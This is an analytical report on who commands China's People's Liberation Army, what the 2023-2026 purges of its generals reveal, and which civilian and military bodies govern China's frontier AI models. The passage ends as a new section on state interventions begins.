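# The People's Liberation Army and Control of Advanced AI in China

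## Who commands the People's Liberation Army, and what would it mean for it to control AI?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It has four services (an army, a navy, an air force and the Rocket Force, which operates missiles) and four smaller forces that support them with satellites, cyber operations, information networks and logistics. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, commands all of them as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that is the PLA's high command. Chinese leaders want the PLA to speed up its "intelligentization" by 2027, according to the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). "Intelligentization" is the PLA's term for warfare that uses AI throughout sensing, decision-making, command and weapons.

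A state with a clear lead in AI might make a bid for dominance, an attempt to turn that lead into lasting power that other states could not resist. If China's leaders made such a bid, would the PLA hold the most advanced Chinese AI, shape what others did with it, or only use it? Would military control make the use of that power more aggressive or more constrained? Both answers depend on who gives the PLA its orders.

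### A party army

According to the Asia Society, the PLA exists to serve the Communist Party and not the People's Republic, whereas the US Army exists to serve the United States. This makes the PLA a party army rather than a national army, which serves the state regardless of who governs it. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) traces the principle to a 1929 conference at Gutian, where the Party established its absolute leadership over the Red Army, the PLA's forerunner, and formalised the rule that "the Party commands the gun". The Communist Party of China (2023) still claims "absolute leadership" over the PLA in the English text of its constitution.

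Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) also puts the armed forces under the Party's leadership, although neighbouring articles say they "belong to the people" and require them to observe the state constitution. The legislature formally decides on war and peace, but the CMC commands the troops.

Formally there are two Central Military Commissions (CMCs), one of the Party and one of the state, normally with the same members. The Party's Central Committee chooses the Party commission, and the legislature votes the same people into the state commission four to six months later. Snape points out in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that two men could each have claimed to be chairman if a crisis had occurred in that interval, and that until 2017 only the state constitution made the chairman responsible for the whole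 commission. Xi had the same rule added to the Party constitution that year. He has also entrenched the norm that the Party leader chairs the CMC, which often did not hold before him. For example, Jiang Zemin stayed on as chairman from 2002 to 2004 while Hu Jintao led the Party.

The State Council, China's civilian cabinet, has some authority over defence funding and industry. Under the defence law, it leads and administers defence research and production, while the CMC determines which weapons and equipment the forces should have, plans their development, and works with the State Council on research and production. The National People's Congress also provided for a joint mechanism for the two bodies to settle major defence issues.

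### From the chairman to the theatre commands

The CMC, which has its own Joint Operations Command Center, sends operational orders to five theatre commands, each responsible for a region. The Eastern Theater Command, for example, would direct operations across the Taiwan Strait. The services are outside this chain of command. Since the reforms of 2015 and 2016, their headquarters have recruited, trained and equipped the forces that theatre commanders use, as Wuthnow (2025) explains in *A New Step in China’s Military Reform*.

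Four powerful general departments, whose heads sat on the CMC, used to stand between the chairman and the troops. Xi broke them up and moved many of their functions to 15 new departments, commissions and offices inside the CMC (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019, *Central Military Commission Reforms*). He also took the title of commander-in-chief of the Joint Operations Command Center, which gives him a more direct channel to the theatres.

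The legal basis for this is the chairman responsibility system, the rule that final authority over all military matters belongs to the CMC chairman personally. The defence law covers it in a single sentence. The details are in internal CMC work rules that the PLA has not published, but Snape reconstructs part of them from a 2018 article in a Chinese journal. According to this account, the chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, significant changes of organisation, military budgets and spending on major projects, and the research, development and import of major weapons. He signs every document issued in the CMC's name. The vice chairmen, who had considerable autonomy under Hu, now "assist" the chairman and need his permission even to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

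Three mechanisms are meant to make the rule effective. Lower bodies must ask for instructions and report what they did in response, inspectors check compliance, and the staff must give the chairman verified information. If the account of the rules is right, a large military AI programme would need Xi's approval several times: as weapons research, as a major expense and, if it required new units, as a change of organisation.

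Signing rights do not give Xi time or expertise, though. Wuthnow calls him a part-time CMC chairman, busy mostly with political, diplomatic and economic affairs, and doubts that he can give much attention to information warfare or guide the forces that conduct it. In April 2025, the other members of the commission lacked high-tech backgrounds too. Wu (2026) reported in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* that by October 2026 the CMC had shrunk to Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin. An AI programme could therefore have Xi's signature but still depend largely on the judgment of the officers and engineers who proposed it. Snape is more inclined to think that the new reporting channels make up for some of the lost advice, but concedes that outsiders cannot tell whether they work as intended.

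### The Party inside the unit

Every PLA unit from the company level up has both a commander and a political officer, who is called a political commissar at regimental level and above. The two officers are equals, and neither can decide important matters alone. The unit's Party committee makes those decisions, and its standing committee of five or six leading members makes them day to day. The commissar is typically the standing committee's secretary and the commander its deputy secretary.

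Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, writes that the standing committee decides any "major issue", whether it concerns military affairs, personnel or logistics. The commander then carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar the political part, which covers Party policy, discipline and political education. According to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper, the aim is to keep operations in line with Party directives. In an emergency the commander may act alone and report to the committee afterwards.

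Critics say the system causes delay and has no clear way to resolve a dispute between two equals. Lim thinks this criticism is overstated because most military decisions are not urgent, but accepts that nobody has defined an emergency very precisely. This matters for AI because much of what the PLA hopes to gain from it is speed. A planning tool that produces options in seconds saves little time if a committee then has to meet, so its practical value depends partly on how freely commanders invoke the emergency exception.

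According to ORCA, a research organisation, the Party constitution makes the CMC responsible for Party work and political work in the armed forces, and commissars report up the military chain, never to civilian Party authorities. They therefore don't serve as the civilian Party's monitors inside the military. Their promotion depends on the same unit whose faults they should expose, which gives them a reason to help the commander hide those faults. Xi's anti-corruption campaign caught as many commissars as officers of other kinds. Some scholars whom Lim cites argue that commissars have always been weaker than commanders in practice, and that commanders and their subordinates outnumber them on the committees.

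Xi responded by separating the discipline inspectors from the commissar system and giving them more independence. In 2018 the CMC sent out six inspection teams solely to check whether units were complying with the chairman responsibility system. In July 2025 the CMC issued new rules for political officers. The PLA has withheld the text, so *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* (Tang, 2025) relies on 18 articles in official media. The articles stress loyalty to the Party centre (meaning Xi) and fair promotion. They also praise political officers who lead training at the front or take over commands, which suggests the PLA wants its political officers to be more like commanders.

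Most of these supervisors are military personnel who answer to the CMC. Tang notes that the Party's main discipline commission, a civilian body, has gained some authority over personnel cases, but this falls well short of routine oversight. A civilian Party office that wanted to know what a PLA unit was doing with an AI model would have few ways to find out on its own and would probably have to go through the chairman.

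### The 2024 reorganisation

In April 2024, Xi reorganized the units with the most data, and so the most obvious use for AI. He abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had combined the PLA's space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units since the end of 2015. Its space and network departments became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force (Dahm 2024, *A Disturbance in the Force*), and Xi also created an Information Support Force. All three answer directly to the CMC, at a grade below the theatre commands.

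The PLA gave no reason for dissolving the Strategic Support Force. Some analysts suspect corruption, or think the force was only an incubator for newer ones. Wuthnow finds both explanations weak. He thinks the headquarters had become an extra layer of management that did little to coordinate its parts and made it harder for Xi to see what was happening in sensitive programmes.

Each of the new forces collects or moves information on a very large scale. The Aerospace Force runs the PLA's space and counterspace operations. By the end of 2024, China had more than 500 satellites capable of intelligence and surveillance work. The Cyberspace Force handles cyber and electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, and psychological and influence operations, according to the Department of War. The Information Support Force runs the networks that connect the rest of the PLA. Wuthnow quotes a PLA senior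 colonel who wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and only 15 percent on operational questions, and who expected integrated networks to reverse those proportions. Wuthnow guesses that the force will bring in AI tools for commanders, which is reasonable given its mission.

Theatre commanders do not command any of these forces directly and have to go through the centre to use them. The satellites, networks and cyber units that would feed a military AI system are therefore close to the chairman, at least on the organisation chart. Wuthnow worries that the new forces could become fiefdoms under a small and overstretched CMC, with leaders who withhold embarrassing facts, as the Strategic Support Force may have done.

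### Holding, shaping and using AI

An army *holds* AI when it possesses the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) and the computing power to run them, and decides what the model does. In the clearest case, the army owns the data centre and the only copy of the weights, so no company can refuse it a task or switch the system off. Chinese law would support such an arrangement if defence money had paid for the model. The National People's Congress counts technologies that derive from state defence funding and serve national defence as defence assets. These belong to the state, and defence takes priority over any civilian use of them. A model that a company trains with its own money, for its own customers, seems to fall outside this definition.

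*Shaping* means setting priorities and requirements for those who hold the AI. For example, the PLA might specify a model that can interpret satellite images aboard a ship with a poor connection, and a company might train it on its own machines. The PLA has decided what the model is for, but the company keeps the weights and the know-how. The CMC's legal power to determine weapons and equipment is a power to shape. It can be strong when the supplier has no other customer, but a company with hundreds of millions of civilian users has less reason to accept the military's requirements.

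*Using* AI means running systems that others built and can withdraw. A staff office might download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and use it to summarise reports on a local server. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that outsiders can host and modify such a model themselves. This case is therefore close to holding AI, since the office has its own copy of the weights and the developer cannot take it back, though it can withhold the next version. The copy gives the PLA no lead over foreign governments, which can download the same file, and a bid for dominance needs a lead. The office also inherits the model's hidden faults. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns American users that Chinese open-weight models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and a Chinese officer who downloads one has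 much the same problem.

An army can move between these positions, and military-civil fusion, the policy of making civilian technology serve the military and vice versa, exists partly to help it do so. Its starting position depends on the AI that China has. In July 2026 the most capable Chinese model was probably Kimi K3, an open-weight system from Moonshot AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Mozilla puts Chinese open-weight models about four months behind the American frontier, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. They are further behind in some skills that an army would value. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint US-UK test of cyberattack ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals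 in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The gap in computing power is far wider. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the American chip designer Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential component of AI chips, as its Chinese rival Huawei.

Chips are scarce, so if the PLA wanted its own frontier AI, meaning a model as capable as the best of its time, it would have to compete with China's AI companies for them, and someone would have to decide who went without. Xi is the only official with authority over both the army and the civilian side of the Party.

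## What do the purges of 2023 to 2026 show about who controls the army?

Xi has used his authority over the army to remove most of its senior generals. The removals began in 2023 among the officers who ran China's missiles and bought its weapons, and in January 2026 they reached Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer. Generals who cannot stop Xi from removing them are poorly placed to take control of China's best AI against his wishes. Xi may also hesitate to give them such powerful technology, because he has repeatedly had to dismiss generals he chose himself.

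### From the Rocket Force to the high command

The 2023 cases came from the Rocket Force and the system that develops and buys the PLA's weapons. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force went back to its creation in 2015, and that Xi has purged all four of its past commanders. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his post in October 2023, amid rumours that his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, was also under investigation.

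Miao Hua, who ran the CMC's Political Work Department, followed in November 2024. That department keeps the political files on senior officers and recommends them for promotion. He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman, was purged in October 2025, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). Later that month the Party's Central Committee made Zhang Shengmin, a Rocket Force general and the military's chief discipline inspector, a vice chairman. AFP's *China promotes Rocket Force general after graft purge* (2025) reported the appointment as a consequence of the purge.

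On 24 January 2026 the government announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department, which plans combat operations and training. Zhang Youxia had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally and was one of the few leading officers with combat experience, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). His family had also been close to Xi's for decades.

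The formal steps took most of the year:

- In May, China sentenced Wei and Li to death with a reprieve for graft. Chinese courts normally commute such a sentence to life imprisonment after two years.
- In June, six other generals lost their seats in the legislature, along with a former Party chief of Xinjiang and a senior financial regulator, according to the journalist Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*.
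- On 28 August, China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from the state CMC, seven months after announcing the investigations. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) noted that this left two active members out of an original seven.
- On 21 September, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, approved their expulsion from the Party and the military.
- On 29 October, the Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, including theirs, and elected Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026), a list of the meeting's personnel changes, counts 24 full members of the committee and nine alternates among those expelled.

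The October meeting left the CMC at two members, though it would have been a natural occasion to refill it. Xi has filled lower posts faster. By early November, observers had identified new theatre commanders from the insignia and seating at a gathering in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). The anti-corruption campaign has also reached the defence industry. In August, a former deputy director of the industry's regulator was sentenced to ten years in prison for bribery, according to AsiaOne's *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026).

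### How many officers have gone

The most systematic count comes from Lin and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Their database covers only generals and lieutenant generals, because open sources contain too little about lower ranks. They count an officer as purged if the Party has expelled him or the authorities have dismissed him, and as potentially purged if he has missed important meetings. By 24 February 2026 they had found 36 purged officers since 2022 and 65 potentially purged ones, a total of 101.

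Almost two-thirds of the total therefore rests on absences, which can have other causes. Wang Qiang, then head of the Central Theater Command, disappeared from view but later reappeared. Dong Jun, the current defence minister, seems to have kept his post after an investigation. But official confirmation is slow. Investigations can take up to a year, and the Party can punish a member of its Central Committee only after a full meeting has reviewed the case. Fourteen generals and five lieutenant generals were absent from the October 2025 meeting, in addition to those the Party had already expelled. The October 2026 meeting probably confirmed some of the suspected cases, although its 33 expulsions also included civilians.

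The losses at the top are very large, even with a generous allowance for mistakes. Of the 47 officers who held the rank of general in 2022 or reached it afterwards, Lin and colleagues class 41 as purged or potentially purged. Xi himself had promoted 35 officers to that rank since 2020. Investigators appear to have looked into 32 of them, and only three of those seem to have survived the investigations. The political scientist Taylor Fravel compared the database with the PLA's 176 senior leadership posts and found that the missing and purged officers had held about 52 percent of them.

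The purges hit the Rocket Force hardest, followed by the army and the navy. In the Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea, they removed the commander, the political commissar and five deputy commanders. The air force lost far fewer officers, and both officers Xi promoted to general in 2025 came from it.

The forces with the most obvious uses for AI also lost relatively few leaders. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Force still had all its leaders. The Aerospace Force and the Information Support Force had kept their commanders, though the latter had probably lost its political commissar. But these forces had fewer senior posts than a service such as the army, and they were less than two years old, so their leaders had had less time to get into trouble in those jobs. Their low losses therefore do not show that Xi trusts them more or wanted to protect technical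 programmes.

### The end of a bargain?

Since Deng Xiaoping's time, many scholars have described relations between the Party and the army as "conditional compliance", in which the PLA gives the Party political loyalty in return for considerable autonomy in military affairs. Ellis Joffe coined the term and James Mulvenon developed the model. The bargain is unwritten, so scholars infer it from behaviour, above all from what Party leaders could have done to the army but chose not to do.

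In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders describes how this restraint worked under Xi. Each part of the force received its proportional share of senior promotions. Officers advanced by age group, and those who waited their turn eventually got a chance to compete for the top jobs. The army also policed itself, through commissars and discipline inspectors in uniform. Xi claimed the right under the chairman responsibility system to make every military decision, but he left these arrangements mostly alone, even in the reforms of 2015 and 2016.

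Xi's first round of purges, from 2013 to 2015, stayed within the same limits. It targeted corruption, generals loyal to his political rivals and resistance to the coming reforms. Wuthnow compared the two rounds and found, according to Saunders's summary, that the first largely spared the most senior leaders, especially the operational commanders, although they were complicit in widespread corruption. The most senior operational officer purged was Fang Fenghui, head of the General Staff Department. The round that began in 2023 targeted the people the first had spared, in stages that isolated Zhang Youxia before Xi moved against him.

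Saunders explains the change by arguing that Xi's reliance on trusted generals failed. Xi could not supervise the army alone and needed allies inside it. Because he respected the PLA's customs, he had to choose them from a small group of officers with the right age and experience. Most or all of these officers had taken part in corruption, including paying for their posts. Zhang Youxia appeared to be Xi's most important ally among them. Saunders suspects that the Rocket Force and weapons scandals then convinced Xi that he could not rely on trusted generals or on the army to police itself. Saunders thinks the purges that followed ended Xi's respect for the PLA's institutional interests and may have broken the bargain.

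The "may" is justified because the evidence is almost entirely about personnel, while autonomy in military affairs also covers training, operational planning and the choice of weapons. A purge proves that Xi can decide who the generals are, but it is much weaker evidence that he now directs their daily work or decides which AI systems they ask for. He might well purge one group of generals and then leave the technical questions to the next, because he has no more time for those questions than before. Saunders also expects that a successor with less power and fewer military contacts might have to give the army back some autonomy.

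### Why did Xi do it?

Corruption is the usual official reason for the purges, and there is plenty of evidence of it. The recent scandals centre on the PLA's procurement system, which Zhang Youxia ran from 2012 to 2017 with Li Shangfu as his deputy, according to the Asia Society. But if nearly every senior officer was corrupt, Xi could have removed almost any of them for it, so corruption doesn't explain why he removed these men in particular. It is also hard to see how a campaign purely against corruption would have ended with the promotion of Zhang Shengmin, who survived the purges. Saunders cites evidence that he was himself under investigation for corruption in September 2023, and concludes that he must have informed on his colleagues, though that conclusion is a guess.

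Official statements also stress disloyalty. The *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, wrote that Zhang Youxia and Liu had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority as chairman. In September the leadership added that the two men had "formed cliques and factions" and that their political and economic wrongdoing was intertwined. These accusations fit a common suspicion that Zhang Youxia had gained too much influence in the army. Miao's fall fits as well, since someone who recommends officers for promotion can easily build a following.

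Xi may also have concluded that his generals were failing to deliver a modern force. The first submarine of the nuclear-powered Zhou class sank at a shipyard in Wuhan in 2024, and Chinese analysts have criticised the design of the newest aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*. The charges against Zhang Youxia and Liu included dereliction of duty, and ABC News reported in October 2026 that analysts think the wider campaign increasingly targets underperforming officials. Poor equipment is a plausible reason to dismiss people who buy weapons, but less obviously a reason to dismiss theatre commanders, who have to fight with whatever they receive. Lin and colleagues nevertheless think operational shortcomings played a part in the dismissals in the Southern Theater Command.

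The explanation with the least public evidence is a disagreement over policy, such as how soon the PLA should be ready to attack Taiwan. The charges reported in September by Xinhua, the state news agency, do not mention any policy that either general opposed. However, the Party would have good reason to hide such a dispute, and could describe a general who resisted a deadline as having undermined the chairman. Saunders lists responsiveness to Xi's orders as a possible motive, alongside corruption, loyalty and modernisation, but does not claim to know their relative importance.

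The official charges cannot settle this, because they are poor evidence of what the accused did. They are more reliable on dates, each officer's formal status, and what the leadership wants the remaining officers to believe. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the Politburo acted on reports from the CMC. By then the CMC's two members were Xi, whose authority the accused had supposedly undermined, and Zhang Shengmin, their rival. The most plausible account is that Xi lost confidence in his high command for several reasons, and that corruption gave him a case against nearly everyone in it.

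### A strong leader or a distrustful one?

On one reading, the purges show that Xi is strong enough to remove anyone. He dismissed all but one of the CMC's uniformed members, including a vice chairman he had promoted rapidly and another whose family he had known for decades. He met no visible resistance. Saunders thinks Xi is at the height of his power, and points out that lower-ranking generals no longer have superiors who could protect them.

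On the other reading, the purges show that Xi cannot trust his army. Most of the generals he removed were his own choices. He had already strengthened the supervisors in 2016, but several of them probably became corrupt as well, including Zhong Shaojun, a longtime civilian aide he had placed in the CMC's General Office to watch the military for him. If Xi had known what was going on, he would hardly have promoted 35 generals and then had nearly all of them investigated.

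These readings are compatible, because Xi can clearly dismiss officers but seems to have had much less ability to know what they were doing. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) describes both stronger control for Xi and doubts about the army's readiness for war. Xi's appointments in 2026 suggest that he sees the weakness in his oversight. In July he promoted Wang Gang, the air force commander, and Zhang Shuguang, the new head of the CMC's discipline inspection commission, to general (China Military, *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general*, 2026). The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* takes these promotions as a sign that managing the PLA internally is still his most urgent military task.

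Either way, the PLA is in no position to seize advanced AI while Xi is in charge, but the two readings differ on what he might choose to give it. If he is confident in his control, he could let the army hold a frontier model, since he could dismiss anyone who misused it. If he distrusts his officers, he has more reason to leave the weights with a company or a civilian body and let the army use the model under supervision. Dismissing a general would not undo what the general had done with the model, and Xi's inspectors missed years of ordinary bribery. But distrust could also lead him to replace some of the officers' judgment with machines, if he thought he could control the machines better.

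### Four ways to control the army

Saunders describes four models that Xi might follow from here, and doubts that any of them would solve the problem.

Xi could keep the present structure and fill it with younger generals. Most operational commanders serve in a single region until they reach deputy corps leader grade, so the younger generals probably have shallower networks than the men they would replace, and may be more compliant. But they come from the same army, which Saunders calls "a somewhat dirty pool", and Xi would still need someone to select them. He tried something similar in 2022, when he made He Weidong a vice chairman, skipping a grade. He Weidong was removed three years later. Few experienced alternatives remain. Lin and colleagues found that only 17 of the 67 military members and alternates on the Central Committee had not been purged or investigated by February 2026.

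Xi could also rebuild political work and supervision to make officers more loyal and more afraid. Saunders would expect closer monitoring of generals' communications, tighter checks on contracts, and regular rotation of commissars and inspectors so that they do not befriend the people they watch. But Xi did much of this in 2016, and the supervisors became corrupt too. To prevent that from happening again, he would have to decide senior promotions personally or find an officer who reliably applied his preferences.

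A third possibility is what Saunders calls "permanent revolution", in which Xi transfers and purges senior officers so often that they never become confident enough to disobey or steal. They would also never learn their jobs properly or get to know their colleagues, and they would worry constantly about being purged next. This turnover would especially harm AI projects, which take years and need someone senior to defend them. It could also backfire on Xi, because frightened generals have a reason to try to remove him.

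Finally, Xi could have outsiders monitor the army. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles civilian intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, could gain access to the PLA's communications and operations and take over more of its role in domestic security. Many authoritarian governments have their security services watch one another, but the PLA's autonomy prevented this in China. The army would lose a great deal, because secrecy has been one of its main sources of bureaucratic power. But the new monitors could also become corrupt, and Xi would then have to worry about powerful security ministries as well as a powerful army. Of the four options, this one would change the most for AI, because civilian officials would no longer have to go through the chairman to find out what military units were doing with a model.

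Saunders predicts younger generals, modest improvements in political work and monitoring, and Xi spending more of his own time on the PLA. Events since then fit this fairly well. Shortly before 3 December 2026 the CMC issued new measures on selecting and appointing officers, which Xinhua's *中央军委印发《关于加强和改进选人用人工作的若干措施》* (2026) summarises. They cover assessment, promotion, rotation between posts and supervision. Loyalty to the Party comes first in the list of qualities officers should have, ahead of practical achievements and honesty. The summary leaves out the mechanisms, so it is unclear who will judge loyalty or whether the rotation will apply to the inspectors. There is no comparable sign that the MSS or the police have gained access to the army.

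### What the purges do to readiness

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues checked 52 key leadership posts and found that only 11 had a regular occupant. Another 23 had acting or interim officers, 12 appeared to be vacant, and there was no information on about six. In August, CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands, but many other senior roles still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders.

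Outsiders often have to work out even who is in command from photographs. CMSI (2026), a research institute at the US Naval War College, concluded that Vice Admiral Zhang Zheng was leading the navy because he sat in the commander's usual seat during its Spring Festival greetings. Protocol matters so much in the PLA that the seating is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't show how much authority an acting commander has.

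Routine operations have continued. The PLA's overall activity around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan increased in 2025, although activity around Taiwan fell slightly late in the year and individual ships spent less time near Japan. Large exercises seem to have suffered more. In 2024 the PLA held two big exercises around Taiwan and began each within three or four days of the event that provoked it. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin the April exercise and 12 to begin the December one. The April exercise also looked improvised, and the Eastern Theater Command did not announce the exercise's name until the second day. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and the number involving several services fell from four to none.

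Lin and colleagues connect these changes with the loss of commanders in the Eastern Theater Command and of planners in the Joint Staff Department. The timing fits, but two Taiwan exercises a year are a very small sample, and political leaders may have had their own reasons to wait. Lin and colleagues also note that the December exercise, held after Yang Zhibin became theatre commander, looked more like those of 2024. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #13* (2026) is more cautious about what that exercise shows, since it came only a week after Yang's promotion. The chain of command may have survived the turnover intact. Beijing may equally have scripted the exercise, leaving Yang little to decide, or staged it to counter the impression that the army was in trouble. If Beijing did script it, its success is weak evidence of how new commanders would handle a real war, where they would have to respond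 to an enemy's unplanned moves.

Saunders expects serious disruption to operations that need a lot of coordination, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and a much smaller effect on minor operations and training. He thinks the PLA may improve over the medium term because the officers who move up will be better educated and will have spent more of their careers in the theatre commands, where the services work together.

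The same timetable probably applies to AI. An acting commander can keep patrols going, but Lin and colleagues doubt that interim leaders have the authority or experience to make larger changes in the PLA's direction. Putting AI into command and planning is such a change, because someone has to decide which procedures to give up and take the blame if the system fails. The PLA's target for faster intelligentization is 2027, and many of these decisions now fall to officers who are new to their posts or unsure whether they will keep them.

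## Who governs China's frontier AI, civilian bodies or the Central Military Commission?

Civilian bodies write almost all the rules that China's AI companies must follow. They also carried out every recent intervention in those companies for which the responsible body is publicly known. The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands a separate system of military laboratories, universities and weapons buyers, where civilian regulators have little authority. No public evidence shows that the CMC has a formal role in deciding what developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release. But Xi Jinping heads both systems, and much of what the military system does is secret.

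### What each civilian body can order

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide for American officials preparing for talks with China, gives the fullest account of the civilian bodies. Sheehan warns that the turf wars between them are hard to understand from outside, so parts of the account are informed speculation.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct power over AI companies. It leads the drafting and enforcement of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. Companies must register their models and put them through tests before deployment. The CAC also polices transfers of data abroad and can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court, according to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs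 Anthropic named*. For most of the past five years, its tests were about politics, above all whether a model's output would get around censorship. More recently, the CAC and its subordinate organisations have turned to cyberattacks, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and the loss of human control over AI.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has power over money, computing infrastructure and foreign investment. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently told it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The leadership never announced this role, and Sheehan cannot say how, or how well, the NDRC performs it. The NDRC and the commerce ministry also lead the security review of foreign investments, which can block the sale of an AI company.

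The NDRC influences computing power mainly through planning. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new five-year plan, the analyst Kendra Schaefer describes a national network that would pool computing power and send work to data centres with spare capacity. Planners in Beijing would also get more control over where local governments build new data centres. These powers would let planners steer construction and use idle machines, but would not give them the right to take chips from Alibaba. The plan also encourages organisations to move their work to commercial clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's, which would put companies in control of more of China's computing.

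The State Council's AI Plus plan, which the NDRC leads, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It gives officials targets and reasons to spend money, but it doesn't specify what AI developers should build. The five-year plan adds government purchases of computing services, national collections of training data and cheaper computing for small firms. Ben Murphy, another contributor to DigiChina, notes that leading companies would also get "greater autonomy" over technical choices in state-funded projects. On paper, the planners are giving companies more freedom over how they do research while trying to direct where the results are used.

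The Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office. The ministry advises the leadership on where AI is going and funds major national projects, to which it can attach conditions. It has had little part in domestic AI regulation since 2023 and has little domestic leverage over companies that do not need its grants. The reform plan that revived the commission also gave it the task of coordinating military and civilian science. The commission is therefore the most likely place for the PLA to have a formal voice in civilian AI research, but the Party has not published a full list of its members.

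The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work behind them. Its institutes write industry standards and test and certify products. The ministry also supervises the defence industry regulator, which gives it closer ties to weapons makers than the CAC has. The security ministries have narrower roles. The police enforce the rules, and the MSS helps test AI for risks related to software vulnerabilities.

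China's civilian bodies often act together on AI. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued opinions on AI agents. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the opinions as the basis for China's first dedicated policy on agents, meant to both speed up development and strengthen security. The PLA has an interest in how agents develop because it could use them for planning and cyber operations. But no military body was among the issuers, as one would expect for a civilian market policy.

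### What the CMC controls

The CMC has its own bodies for the same kinds of work. Its Equipment Development Department oversees the development, testing and purchase of weapons, while its Science and Technology Commission advises on emerging technologies and sponsors research into them. Each service also buys equipment for its own needs.

Much of the army's research takes place in two institutions directly under the CMC. The Academy of Military Sciences develops doctrine and, since a 2017 reorganisation, has also had institutes working on AI and unmanned systems. The National University of Defense Technology trains officers and has long experience with supercomputers. It built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016, which was installed at a civilian computing centre in Guangzhou.

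The CMC has powers over these institutions that civilian bodies lack over private companies. It can choose their projects, appoint their directors, assign their staff and classify their results. If one of them trained a model on its own machines, the army would have full control of that model.

Civilian regulators have little authority over the military's AI. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves rules on military data to the CMC, and the Cybersecurity Law does the same for military networks. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. They contain no special clause for the army, but a model that officers run on a closed military network is not a public service and so falls outside them. If a company sold the army a modified version of its chatbot, it would still need the CAC's approval for the public version, but the CAC would have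 no obvious authority over the military version.

It is much less clear that the CMC's institutions could build frontier AI. None of them is known to have trained a model that rivals Moonshot's Kimi K3. A classified programme could have trained one, but it would have needed many scarce chips and engineers whom companies also want. The purges have also brought down former heads of the Equipment Development Department, including Zhang Youxia and Li Shangfu.

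### Does the army have a say over commercial developers?

A military body could influence a company such as DeepSeek by controlling when it releases a model, how much computing power it has, or what its staff may do. Civilian agencies formally control release. The Cyberspace Administration of China decides whether a model can go to the Chinese public, and the commerce and science ministries are drafting controls on what can go abroad. Companies buy or rent their own computing power within limits that civilian agencies set. Only control over staff is unclear, because the authorities have not said who decides which researchers may travel.

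There is no publicly documented case of the CMC or any other military body ordering a commercial AI developer to delay a release, give up computing power or reassign researchers. The army can shape the products it buys, but being a customer gives it no authority over the developer's other work. One way the state might take over an AI laboratory is through its emergency powers to requisition civilian property.

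Sheehan's description of who does what in Chinese AI policy also mentions no military body. This is only modest evidence, because the guide is about which officials Americans should talk to, and the army would be an unlikely choice. The Chinese delegation to the 2024 AI talks with the United States is slightly stronger evidence, since China chose its members. It included officials from the foreign ministry, the CAC, the NDRC, the science and industry ministries and the Party's foreign affairs commission, but nobody from the army.

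### Who acted when the state intervened

Formal powers may differ from real ones, so it helps to look at who acted when the state wanted something from an AI company.

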